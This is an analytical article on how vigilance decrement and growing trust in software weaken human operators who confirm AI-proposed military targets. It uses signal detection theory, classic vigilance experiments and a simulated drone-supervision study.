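# Vigilance decrement and trust drift in long shifts of target confirmation

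## The confirming operator's task and how its success is measured

In many weapon systems, software searches drone video, satellite images or records about people for possible targets, and a person confirms or rejects each one before an attack can go ahead. The person is there to catch the software's mistakes, but two processes can weaken this check. The first is the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as someone keeps watching without a real break. *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research (Gawron, 2019), traces it back to radar operators in the Second World War. The second, trust drift, is slower. People who work for weeks with an aid that is usually right may come to trust it more and check it less. A short trial with fresh, alert operators gives neither process much time to act, which affects how far anyone can rely on the results.

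A *nomination* is an object or person that the software proposes as a target. The *confirming operator* is the person who must accept or reject it.

### One confirmation from start to finish

The confirming operator's task is fairly well documented for Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models find and label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, marking each with a yellow box. A person validates the label. The user can then select the target, compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects, all in one program.

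A summer 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, followed the same steps on a small scale. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps then examined the pictures themselves. They agreed that the target was a tank (a decommissioned one), and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

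Confirming a person is a different job because the operator has to read a file. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional case in which software gives a man seven points out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, exactly the cut-off. His file lists social media posts, contacts, phone calls and camera sightings near a base. The analyst has three minutes, cannot check the machine translation of the posts, skips part of the evidence and confirms. The case illustrates why a file takes longer to check than a picture, because each item can be wrong in its own way.

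Operators may get much less than three minutes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, reports that army leaders hoped firing units would choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If twenty people, roughly the size of the corps' targeting cell, shared the work and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

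The confirmation may be one check among several or nearly the last. The reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that people had worked at six points in the decision loop and computers were replacing them at three, though a human still made the final decision to strike. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, describes a tighter arrangement where an operator approves the target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

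### Four outcomes and two rates

A nomination is either correct or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Accepting a correct nomination lets the attack go on as intended. Rejecting a wrong one catches the machine's mistake. Accepting a wrong one is a commission error, and it can kill people nobody meant to attack. Rejecting a correct one loses time and possibly a real target.

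Two rates describe the operator's performance:

- catch rate = wrong nominations rejected ÷ all wrong nominations
- false rejection rate = correct nominations rejected ÷ all correct nominations

Neither is any use alone. An operator who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

Both rates also require knowing which nominations were wrong. That's easy for a tank in an exercise, but for a man with a risk score it depends on what would have made him a legitimate target, which people can dispute. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, face a similar difficulty with unfair outputs, where one has to choose a standard of fairness before counting errors. In combat, the truth about a nomination may never come out, so testers can measure a catch rate far more easily than commanders can.

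### Sensitivity and criterion

An operator can miss wrong nominations because they look like correct ones, or because the operator requires strong evidence before rejecting one. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Psychologists developed it for problems such as spotting a faint blip on a noisy radar screen, and Langer and colleagues propose it as a framework for human oversight of AI. In target confirmation, the "signal" is a wrong nomination and the "response" is a rejection.

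The theory assumes that every nomination gives the operator some evidence that it is wrong. Wrong nominations produce more of this evidence on average, but some correct nominations look worse than some wrong ones. On a graph, the two kinds of nomination form overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). The operator sets a threshold on the evidence scale and rejects any nomination above it. The position of that threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, is the criterion, c. A higher c means that the operator demands more evidence of error before rejecting.

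The two rates follow:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false rejection rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, where x counts standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so Φ(0) is 50%. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the centre, and about 16% below one standard deviation under it. (To get the first formula, note that the curve for wrong nominations has its centre at d′/2. The operator catches whatever part of it lies above c, and because the curve is symmetrical, that part is Φ(d′/2 − c).)

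With d′ = 2 and c = 0, the catch rate is Φ(1), or 84%, and the false rejection rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. If the operator becomes more reluctant to reject, so that c rises to 1 while d′ stays at 2, the catch rate falls to 50% and the false rejection rate to 2%. If instead d′ drops to 1 while c stays at 0, the catch rate falls to 69% and the false rejection rate rises to 31%. A change of criterion therefore moves both rates in the same direction, while a loss of sensitivity alone moves them towards each other. If a study reports only the catch rate, readers can't distinguish the two.

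Nobody has published a d′ for target confirmation, but face recognition offers a comparison for judging whether 2 is realistic. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), Edakoth, Howard and colleagues showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces that commercial algorithms would accept as matches. Each person judged nine false matches and three true ones. The reviewers caught between 79% and 91% of the false matches, but also rejected a third of the true ones. Their d′ ran from 1.24 to 1.81. With rejection as the response, c ran from about −0.18 to −0.46, a lean towards rejecting (Edakoth and colleagues count "same person" as the signal, which reverses the sign). Putting a d′ of 1.81 and a c of −0.46 into the formulas gives rejection rates of 91% for false matches and 33% for true ones.

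The baseline operator discriminates a little better than untrained people did with sharp, well-lit photographs and no time limit. Most of those people finished within ten minutes, and three quarters of the matches they saw were wrong, which Edakoth and colleagues think may have pushed them towards rejecting. The low catch rate and low d′ both came from the algorithms' strictest setting. A stricter algorithm makes fewer false matches, but the photographs it wrongly matches also look more alike to people. The operator's sensitivity therefore depends partly on the machine's errors, and better software could lower that sensitivity.

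*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a checker's false rejection rate can rise sharply while its catch rate stays high. Five language models had to accept or reject recommendations that came with accounts of the checks supposedly behind them. As those accounts grew longer, the false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, while the catch rate across all five stayed above 99%. Because the checkers were language models, the result is not direct evidence about people.

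The theory has had critics for decades. Gawron lists four objections by the psychologist Donald Broadbent: the curves may not be normal or equally wide, evidence may not fit on a single scale, people don't know how strongly each observation points to a signal, and they aren't always rational. The single-scale objection seems most serious for a file on a person, where the operator has to weigh a phone call against a camera sighting. The simple model is probably adequate for a picture of a possible tank. d′ and c remain useful summaries of the two rates even where the assumptions about the bell curves are only roughly true.

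### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations and 30 of them are wrong. Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000 that the operator decides correctly.

| Operator | Wrong nominations caught (of 30) | Wrong nominations accepted | Correct nominations rejected (of 970) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: d′ = 2, c = 0 | 25 | 5 | 154 | 84% |
| More reluctant to reject: d′ = 2, c = 1 | 15 | 15 | 22 | 96% |
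| Less able to tell: d′ = 1, c = 0 | 21 | 9 | 299 | 69% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 30 | 0 | 97% |

An operator who accepts every nomination has higher accuracy than the baseline operator but lets through six times as many wrong nominations. Correct nominations outnumber wrong ones by 32 to 1, so accuracy depends mostly on how often the operator accepts the correct ones. A unit that tracked only accuracy would see it rise from 84% to 96% as the share of wrong nominations its operators caught fell from 84% to 50%.

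The 3% error share is an assumption for this example. Tech Brew reports US military tests in which Maven, as of 2024, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against about 84% for human analysts. That score doesn't measure the share of wrong nominations that reach an operator. But if 40% of nominations were wrong, an operator who accepted everything would be only 60% accurate, and the problem would be obvious. The better the software, the less an operator's accuracy drops when they miss a larger share of its errors.

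There's a complication, which is that a rational operator *should* become more reluctant to reject when errors are rare. In the formula that Gawron gives for the best criterion, the operator should demand more evidence the rarer the signal is, and less the more a miss costs. With 30 errors in 1,000 and equal costs for both kinds of mistake, the best c for the baseline operator comes out at about 1.7. That operator catches only 23% of the wrong nominations. For c = 0 to be the best choice, accepting a wrong nomination has to count as roughly 32 times worse than rejecting a correct one. Where the nominations are people, plenty of commanders would put the ratio higher than that, but it is a moral and military judgement and the formula can't supply it. (Rare errors also affect how well people keep watching: Gawron notes that detection fell most over a watch when signals were improbable.)

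### Two clocks

The formulas do not include time. Douer and Meyer (2018) also leave it out of their model of a person working with an automated weapon. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, they state that the model assumes stationarity, meaning that the underlying probabilities stay constant, and ignores temporal aspects. A real operator's d′ and c may both change, on two timescales.

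Time on task is how long the operator has worked within a watch without a real break, and rest resets it at least partly. Experience of the aid is everything the operator has seen the software get right or wrong, which accumulates across watches even after sleep. An operator in the first hour of a fortieth watch is fresh but has seen thousands of correct nominations, while a newcomer in the eighth hour of a first watch is tired and has seen far fewer.

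Time on task and experience with the software increase together during a watch, so a decline within one session is hard to interpret. At 50 nominations an hour with 3% wrong, an eight-hour watch includes nearly 400 correct nominations. An operator who catches a smaller share of the errors by the end may be tired, or may have learned that the software is usually right. Rest helps to separate these explanations. If the catch rate recovers overnight, time on task probably caused the decline. If the catch rate is still low when the next watch begins, experience with the software is the more likely cause.

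### Trust, dependence and verification

Studies of how people work with automated aids measure at least trust, dependence and verification, but often discuss them as though they were the same thing. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking operators about it. Dependence is a behaviour, measured as the share of recommendations the operator accepts, whether right or wrong. Verification is looking at the evidence behind a recommendation before accepting it, which studies can record through clicks, eye movements or time spent on the evidence.

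An operator's trust in the software can differ from how much they depend on it. An operator who distrusts it may still accept nearly everything with only four seconds for each decision, while another may trust it completely and open every file because orders require it. High dependence isn't a fault in itself. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses signal detection theory to argue that a person should lean towards accepting what a classification system flags, given how often the system is right.

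Dependence becomes informative once a study separates cases where the machine was right from cases where it was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for cases where people at first disagreed with an AI's advice, counting acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately. It calls accepting correct advice a "hit", so its hit rate is not a catch rate. For target confirmation, the share of wrong nominations that the operator accepts is 100% minus the catch rate.

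Verification is harder to infer from a record of decisions. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's account of an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little indication of why the machine had flagged each item. A log of his clicks would show high dependence, but not whether he had stopped looking or the screen showed him little to look at.

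## How detection falls during a single watch, and why

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why.

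Researchers have run versions of his experiment ever since, asking people to detect rare signals over long periods. If the signal is a wrong nomination, a "hit" in this literature is a catch and a "false alarm" is a false rejection.

### The clock test

Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a blank white dial, one step every second. They had to report each time it jumped two steps at once. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) reports 12 double jumps every 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements, which makes 72 in a full two-hour watch.

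The jump wasn't especially hard to see. A standard feature of such tasks is that the signal is weak but people can clearly perceive it when alerted to it, according to *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories of what this research means for sentries.

Detections dropped sharply between the first and second half-hours, then slid more slowly for the rest of the watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on tank crews, puts the drop after 30 minutes at about 10%. Later experiments showed similar timing. In a 1974 analysis by the psychologist Warren Teichner, which See cites, the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. An operator on an eight-hour watch could therefore lose most of what this process takes away within the first hour. (Mackworth's sessions lasted two hours at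 most, so they can't show whether something else goes wrong in the seventh.)

Mackworth also tried several ways of stopping the decline. One group rested for half an hour between two half-hour sessions, and their detection recovered completely. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting lowered their performance overall, but their detections rose sharply when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. A third group also watched a second board, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) adds that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline.

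Some of the decline may not have been a loss of attention. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies. When the signal was stationary, such as a light that brightened, the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Signals that the eye had to follow, like the clock's pointer, produced larger losses, and he attributed the difference to tired eyes. If he was right, an operator who studies still pictures should lose less than Mackworth's volunteers did, while one who follows drone video might lose about as much. Teichner also complained that most experimenters gave people too little practice and never measured how well they could detect the signal when fresh.

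### Pace, memory and time on the screen

The event rate is one of the most important features of a watch. It is the number of items per minute that a person has to inspect, signal or not. As it rises, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, and their performance declines more steeply during the watch. According to See, detection suffers even when experimenters keep the share of signals constant, so the effect isn't just a matter of signals being rarer in a faster stream.

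Memory load also seemed to matter. In a "successive" task, a person compares each item with a standard held in memory, for example to judge whether a tone is louder than usual. In a "simultaneous" task, everything needed for the judgement is present at once, as when someone listens for a tone inside a burst of noise. Raja Parasuraman tested both kinds of task at two speeds in a 1979 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. People heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which suggests a stricter criterion. Sensitivity (d′) fell only among people who did the memory task at the faster pace. When Parasuraman sorted earlier studies the same way, he also found losses of sensitivity only in fast memory tasks, though not in all of them.

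This rule didn't hold in a larger pool of data. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the great majority. The average effect size was 0.71, in units based on the random variation in people's scores. Fast memory tasks with simple sensory signals averaged 0.72, much as Parasuraman would have expected. But slow tasks with no memory load averaged 0.91 for the same type of signal, although there were only seven such conditions. Slow memory tasks with sensory signals averaged 0.38.

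Detection may decline more steeply in tasks that rely on memory partly because responses have a deadline. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, had 57 students watch pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes. Some could spot a signal by comparing the two letters on the screen, while others had to remember which combination counted. The memory group declined more steeply only when the analysis imposed a deadline on responses. Looking something up in memory takes time, so a person who has slowed down a little is more likely to answer too late.

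Target confirmation doesn't match any of these experiments closely. Fifty nominations an hour is far below the 24 items a minute at which sensitivity losses tended to appear in the studies of the 1970s. Even if one person made all 1,000 of the hourly decisions that US army leaders hoped for, the rate would be about 17 a minute. But the operator has to remember what a real target looks like, so the job is largely a memory task. Sentry duty is too, according to See, who suggests giving guards photographs to compare with what is in front of them.

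Target confirmation probably differs most from these experiments in that a nomination can stay on the screen until someone decides on it, while most of the experiments use signals that vanish. In one experiment that See cites, people detected fewer than a quarter of the signals that lasted half a second, but nearly all of those that lasted four seconds. Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline during a watch if the signals remain in view. An operator with plenty of time should therefore show less decline than Mackworth's volunteers did. A short deadline removes that advantage, because the evidence of an error is then available only briefly.

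*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people who moved abruptly from a slow stream of items to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast rate throughout. An operator would be in a similar position if a quiet watch suddenly filled with nominations.

### Three ways to catch fewer errors

Suppose the baseline operator (d′ = 2, c = 0) catches a smaller share of wrong nominations late in a watch than at the start. The criterion may have risen, sensitivity may have fallen, or the operator may have begun to lapse, confirming some nominations without taking in any of the evidence.

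| What changes | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 84% | 16% |
| The criterion rises to c = 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Sensitivity falls to d′ = 1.5 | 77% | 23% |
| The operator lapses on 10% of nominations and confirms them | 76% | 14% |

The figures for a higher criterion and for lower sensitivity come directly from the formulas for the two rates, but the figures for lapses need an extra step. If the operator confirms 10% of nominations without looking, the catch rate and the false rejection rate both fall by a tenth, because only the other 90% of nominations get a real decision. The catch rate is then 0.9 × 84%, or 76%, and the false rejection rate is 0.9 × 16%, or 14%.

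An operator's catch rate for errors would fall from 84% to 76% if the criterion c rose to about 0.3, if sensitivity d′ fell to about 1.4, or if one nomination in ten got no attention. The catch rate alone therefore cannot show which of these happened. The false rejection rate is more informative because it would be about 10% after the change of criterion, 24% after the loss of sensitivity and 14% with the lapses.

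The rate at which operators reject correct nominations is easier to measure than the rate at which they catch wrong ones, because there are many more correct nominations. An eight-hour watch with 50 nominations an hour, 3% of them wrong, contains 12 errors. The baseline operator catches about ten of them, and an operator whose detection rate has fallen to 76% catches about nine, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 388 correct nominations, the baseline operator rejects about 62. The operator at 76% would reject about 37 if the fall came from a stricter criterion, 55 if it came from lapses and 94 if it came from lower sensitivity.

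Even the two rates together can mislead an analyst who doesn't know about the lapses. Putting 76% and 14% into the standard formulas gives a d′ of about 1.76 and a c of about 0.19. The analyst would conclude that the operator had become both less sensitive and more cautious, when neither had happened. Klein and Feltmate raise this problem for people who look away or daydream during a watch.

A tester can expose lapses in attention by including blatant errors, such as a school bus labelled as a tank. An operator who is paying attention will reject almost all of these, even with a fairly strict criterion for rejection. If 10% of them get through, the operator most likely didn't look at them.

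The standard experiments may exaggerate the harm from lapses. A person in a typical vigilance experiment responds only to signals, so someone who drifts off misses them. A confirming operator has to press something for every nomination, so a lapse might cause a delay instead of an approval, depending on how the software is set up and how habitual confirming has become. The 14% and 76% figures are based on the worse case, in which a lapse leads to an approval.

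### The dispute over sensitivity

Psychologists began to disagree about which of these changes was responsible almost as soon as they could separate them. Klein and Feltmate describe two experimental papers from 1963. In one, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on task to a stricter criterion. In the other, Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand sometimes paused and found that d′ fell.

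Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965, with a flash of light every 3.5 seconds. People had to answer yes or no to each flash and say whether they were sure. d′ didn't fall. This design is closer to target confirmation than most, because every item required a decision.

In 1977 John Swets, one of the founders of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further applications of it. Observers' criteria consistently became stricter during the watch. When d′ did fall significantly, it fell by around 20%. For the baseline operator, that would be a drop from 2 to 1.6, which would lower the catch rate from 84% to 79%.

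The 1995 meta-analysis then moved opinion towards the view that the loss of sensitivity is real and widespread, which Thomson and colleagues disputed in 2016. They argued that people make almost no false alarms in modern vigilance tasks, which tend to be short and easy. When someone becomes more cautious, hits and false alarms should both fall. But if false alarms are already close to zero, they can barely fall further, so the analyst sees only a drop in hits, and the formula gives a lower d′ even if sensitivity hasn't changed.

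Suppose a person with a true d′ of 4 sees 75 harmless items in each block of a test. With c at 0.5, the hit rate is 93% and the false alarm rate is 0.6%, so most blocks contain no false alarms. If c rises to 1, the hit rate falls to 84% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%, so the observed false alarm rate is usually zero again. Because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, researchers substitute a small number such as 1%. With 1% entered for both blocks, the calculated d′ falls from 3.8 to 3.3, although the person's true sensitivity hasn't changed.

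Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures from a stream of words. Most of the other words named everyday objects. For one group, the researchers added lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for signals. They found a loss of sensitivity when they analysed all the responses. When they compared the signals with the lures alone, the criterion still became stricter, but there was no loss of sensitivity.

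Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural faults. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it ignored large parts of the literature. The argument also doesn't overturn the older results, because most conditions in Jane Mackworth and Taylor's experiment produced many false alarms, and d′ still fell.

In 2021, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported it at each strength, early and late in the task. This let them count misses of very strong signals as lapses. They found that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. The following year, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a large set of existing data and found that lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that later work with this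 method supports only the criterion and lapses as robust contributors to the fall in detection.

Klein and Feltmate accept that near-zero false alarms, lapses and guessing can all create a false loss of sensitivity, but they consider it unwarranted to deny that real losses ever happen. They want researchers to sort tasks by type again, using methods that avoid these artefacts. Their position seems right. The evidence for a stricter criterion is strong across many kinds of task, and researchers find lapses when they use methods that can detect them. Real losses of sensitivity are most plausible in fast, demanding tasks, unlike the work of an operator who confirms targets unhurried.

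One proposed solution to the measurement problem is to make the signals weaker, so that people make more false alarms. Harry Jerison, another early vigilance researcher, objected that making few false alarms might be part of watching for rare events, and that an experiment that changed this could study something else. The measurement problem is smaller in target confirmation if operators reject 16% of correct nominations, as the baseline operator does. A short test of operators who reject very few would still have the problem.

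### What the explanations predict

There are at least a dozen theories of why the decline happens. Five of them make usefully different predictions about what would stop it.

See judged in 2014 that resource theory had the broadest support. It treats attention as a limited supply that a watch uses up faster than it refills. Mindlessness theory blames monotony: people slip into responding automatically, and it becomes harder to break the routine when a rare signal arrives. In accounts based on mind wandering, attention doesn't run out, but more of it goes to private thoughts as control over it weakens. (The best-known version is called resource-control theory. Gartenberg and colleagues describe it as a theory in which the control itself runs down, so it overlaps with resource theory.)

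Other researchers think that people weigh effort against reward. Concentrating is unpleasant, and they ease off when it doesn't seem worth it. According to the remaining theory, probability matching, detection falls because people adjust the number of signals they report to the number they expect, not because they tire. They begin by expecting too many, perhaps because practice sessions usually contain far more signals than the real test, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are.

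*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) contrasts resource theory's predictions about feedback with those of theories in which people divide their attention between the task and other things. The table extends the comparison to breaks, incentives and the remaining theories.

| Explanation | A break | Feedback | An incentive |
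|---|---|---|---|
| Attention runs out | Restores detection | Raises detection, but the fall is just as steep | Raises detection, but the fall is just as steep |
| Mindlessness | Helps if it interrupts the routine | Helps if it makes people think about the items again | Helps only if it disrupts the routine |
| Mind wandering | Helps by bringing attention back | Slows or stops the fall | Slows or stops the fall |
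| Effort against reward | Helps if the work feels less unpleasant afterwards | Slows or stops the fall | Slows or stops the fall while the reward lasts |
| Matching the expected frequency | Does little | Depends on what people learn about how common signals are | Does little |

Breaks help, but most of the theories predict that. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. But recovery isn't guaranteed. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people worked for 30 minutes, took a break and worked for 10 more, and their sensitivity was still lower in the last block than in the first.

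Mackworth's telephone call is harder to explain with resource theory. The people who took it had been watching for an hour without rest. If their attention had run out, being urged to try harder shouldn't have restored it so quickly. A resource theorist can answer that they had been holding some effort in reserve, but must then explain separately why they did so.

Mackworth's danger-zone briefing is evidence against probability matching. He told people to expect more signals, which should have made them readier to report one, but the briefing had no effect. They may not have believed him. Klein and Feltmate also cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported matching as a major reason for the stricter criterion, so one failed briefing isn't enough to reject it.

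If matching operates in target confirmation, its effect could be large. The baseline operator rejects about 179 of every 1,000 nominations, although only 30 are wrong. To cut rejections to 30, the operator would have to raise c to about 1.1, and would then catch only 45% of the wrong nominations. A night's sleep wouldn't reverse this, because the operator would still know that errors are rare. Matching is a kind of learning, and in practice it may be hard to distinguish from trust drift.

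### The 2026 feedback experiments

Robison and colleagues used feedback to test resource theory against its rivals. In their main comparison, 99 students watched for a grey 0 among Ds and backward Ds. A new character appeared about once a second for 40 milliseconds, and one in six was a 0. The task lasted 18 minutes, with a ten-second pause after every 90 characters. During the pause, all the students saw a countdown, and half also saw their accuracy score for the previous 90 characters.

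Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell with an effect size of d_z = −1.09 without feedback and −0.40 with it. d_z is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person. If individual changes follow a bell curve, about 86% of students got worse without feedback and about 66% with it. Based on the fitted trends, sensitivity itself (d′) fell by roughly 1.1 over the 18 minutes without feedback and by about 0.5 with it.

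Both groups had the same pauses and did the same work, so a simple version of resource theory predicts that they should have declined equally. A nine-minute version with 595 students had already given a similar result: d_z was −0.60 without feedback and close to zero with it. The artefact that Thomson and colleagues described doesn't explain the fall in the longer experiment very well either, because false alarms rose slightly as hits fell, whereas a stricter criterion would have reduced both. Lapses may also have contributed, since the experiment had no especially easy signals with which to detect them.

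The effect did not appear in a third experiment with 281 students at a more selective university, where sensitivity declined by similar amounts with or without feedback. Robison and colleagues went back to the reasoning tests that many of the students had taken and found that feedback had helped mainly those with lower scores. That may explain the different result, but they hadn't planned the analysis, and the two groups of students could have differed in other ways. The results count against the idea that running out of attention fully explains the decline. They don't show which of the other theories is right, and students' ratings of their own motivation didn't differ between the groups.

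*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* found that executive control and vigilance declined together, which offers some support for resource-control theory. Even so, a single theory is unlikely to explain the whole decrement. Klein and Feltmate think that each theory is partly right and that several processes often operate at once.

### Giving operators breaks and feedback

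A commander can schedule breaks without settling the theory. Feedback is harder to provide, because it normally depends on knowing which nominations were wrong, and in combat nobody may ever find out. According to See, even false feedback improves detection, as does asking people to rate their own performance. But false feedback would be a bad idea for someone approving attacks, because it could make them confident for no reason.

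Planted errors are a better option. See describes a simulation of four-hour sonar watches on four consecutive nights, in which researchers inserted four artificial signals an hour. Operators who received them showed no decline, while a control group got worse between the first and fourth hours. A commander could in principle add known wrong nominations to the stream, if the software made it impossible to fire on them. The operator would then meet errors more often, and somebody would know the right answer to at least a few decisions. The method may work less well with video. A similar experiment with 73 people watching security-camera video for 90 minutes found no statistically significant benefit, possibly because convincing artificial behaviour is hard to insert into video.

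Incentives look less promising, although rewards for good performance improved vigilance in several experiments cited by Robison and colleagues. The crews over the Bay of Biscay missed submarines even though they were protecting Allied ships. If people weigh effort against reward, they probably weigh the reward they can feel from moment to moment. An operator who catches a wrong nomination but never learns that it was wrong gets very little of that reward.

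### Does the decline happen outside the laboratory?

Critics have long suspected that dull experiments cause much of the decline in detection. Robert Mackie asked in 1987 whether vigilance research was ready to guide countermeasures in real operations. Peter Hancock went further in 2013, arguing that researchers largely create the decline by compelling people to stare at displays they didn't choose and have no reason to care about.

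A fair amount of evidence supports the critics. Teichner noted that experimenters had reported declines most often in the simplest situations. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. But in another experiment, watching three displays at once made the decline much worse, so complexity doesn't reliably help. Training can also remove the decline. After several hundred trials, people in one study could detect certain signals automatically, and they then performed steadily throughout.

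The problem first appeared among motivated crews on real patrols, and Mackworth studied it in the laboratory afterwards. See adds several more realistic studies. Detection still declined when researchers replaced simple shapes with pictures of forests and cities. Among 42 professional camera operators who watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants, about 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour and 60% in the second. In an eight-day simulation of ship's watches, 30 bridge officers reacted more slowly and lapsed more often at the end of each four-hour watch than at the start, although the researchers measured this with a separate test rather than by counting missed ships. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes soldiers who became slower to spot enemy silhouettes during three hours of simulated sentry duty. The researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or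 less.

The most telling study may be one from the North American air defence command, where operators identified aircraft entering Canadian airspace. Researchers added simulated aircraft to the live display to measure detection. Time on task had no overall effect, but detection declined on the midnight shift. See counts this as agreement with the laboratory findings, but it supports the critics at least as much, because detection apparently did not decline among people doing their real job on the other shifts.

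Hancock's objection therefore gives some reason not to apply Mackworth's curve unchanged to target confirmation, but it doesn't show that operators are safe. Approving similar nominations for hours could easily become as monotonous as a laboratory task, and some of that work will happen at night. Simulated drone missions of two to four hours are a closer comparison than Mackworth's clock test. A flat curve isn't necessarily reassuring either, since an operator who catches 60% of wrong nominations all day has no vigilance decrement but still misses 40% of them. In the complex monitoring experiments, people whose detection hardly declined over several hours still missed many signals.

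## Simulated drone missions lasting two to four hours

The closest match to target confirmation is still a 2019 study by researchers from the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They had 131 psychology students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, a job that included approving or refusing attacks on tanks that software had marked as enemy.

### Approving attacks on tanks

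Each decision began with a still photograph of terrain containing two to seven tanks. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in proportions and gun barrel length. The software drew red boxes round the tanks it classed as enemies and recommended for or against authorising the strike. The student had 20 seconds before the image disappeared to check the boxes and either confirm the recommendation or click on the other option.

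The students saw 60 images in two hours. In between, they did 60 counting tasks, in which they said how many green diamonds were on a map and the software again suggested an answer. They also answered messages and responded to unidentified aircraft and warning lights. Altogether, a task came up about twice a minute. The researchers kept the workload this light to bring on the tiredness that comes from having too little to do.

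For 67 of the students the software was right 86.7% of the time, and for the other 64 it was right 60% of the time. Everyone had already trained for about an hour with software of the same reliability. (A wrong recommendation could also be advice *against* a legitimate strike, so not all the machine errors in this experiment were of the kind that kills the wrong people.)

The table shows the difference in accuracy between each 15-minute block and the first, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

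| Minutes | Tanks, software 86.7% right | Tanks, software 60% right | Counting, software 86.7% right | Counting, software 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.95 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | −0.28 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 | −0.81 | −1.05 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 | 0.18 | −0.39 |
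| 105–120 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks held fairly steady for 45 minutes, then stayed below its starting level for an hour. It was lowest between 90 and 105 minutes, at about two standard deviations below the start. With the better software the drop was shorter, mainly between 60 and 90 minutes. In both groups accuracy was back at its starting level in the last 15 minutes.

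This decline started late, whereas Mackworth's volunteers showed most of their decline in the first half-hour. The students had several different tasks, which may have delayed their decline, but the experiment had no single-task group for comparison.

Some of the dips in the table may reflect harder images rather than a loss of attention. Each block contained only seven to nine tank images, so one or two hard ones could lower everybody's score. Accuracy on the counting task dropped in both groups at 15–30 minutes and again at 45–60 minutes, with a partial or full recovery in between, which looks more like an effect of the images than of tiredness. The drop on the tanks at 75–90 minutes is almost identical in the two groups and may partly have the same cause. The researchers mention that the number of images and the software's reliability varied somewhat from block to block. A slump that lasts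 a full hour is harder to explain this way, though, so some of the decline probably reflects a loss of attention.

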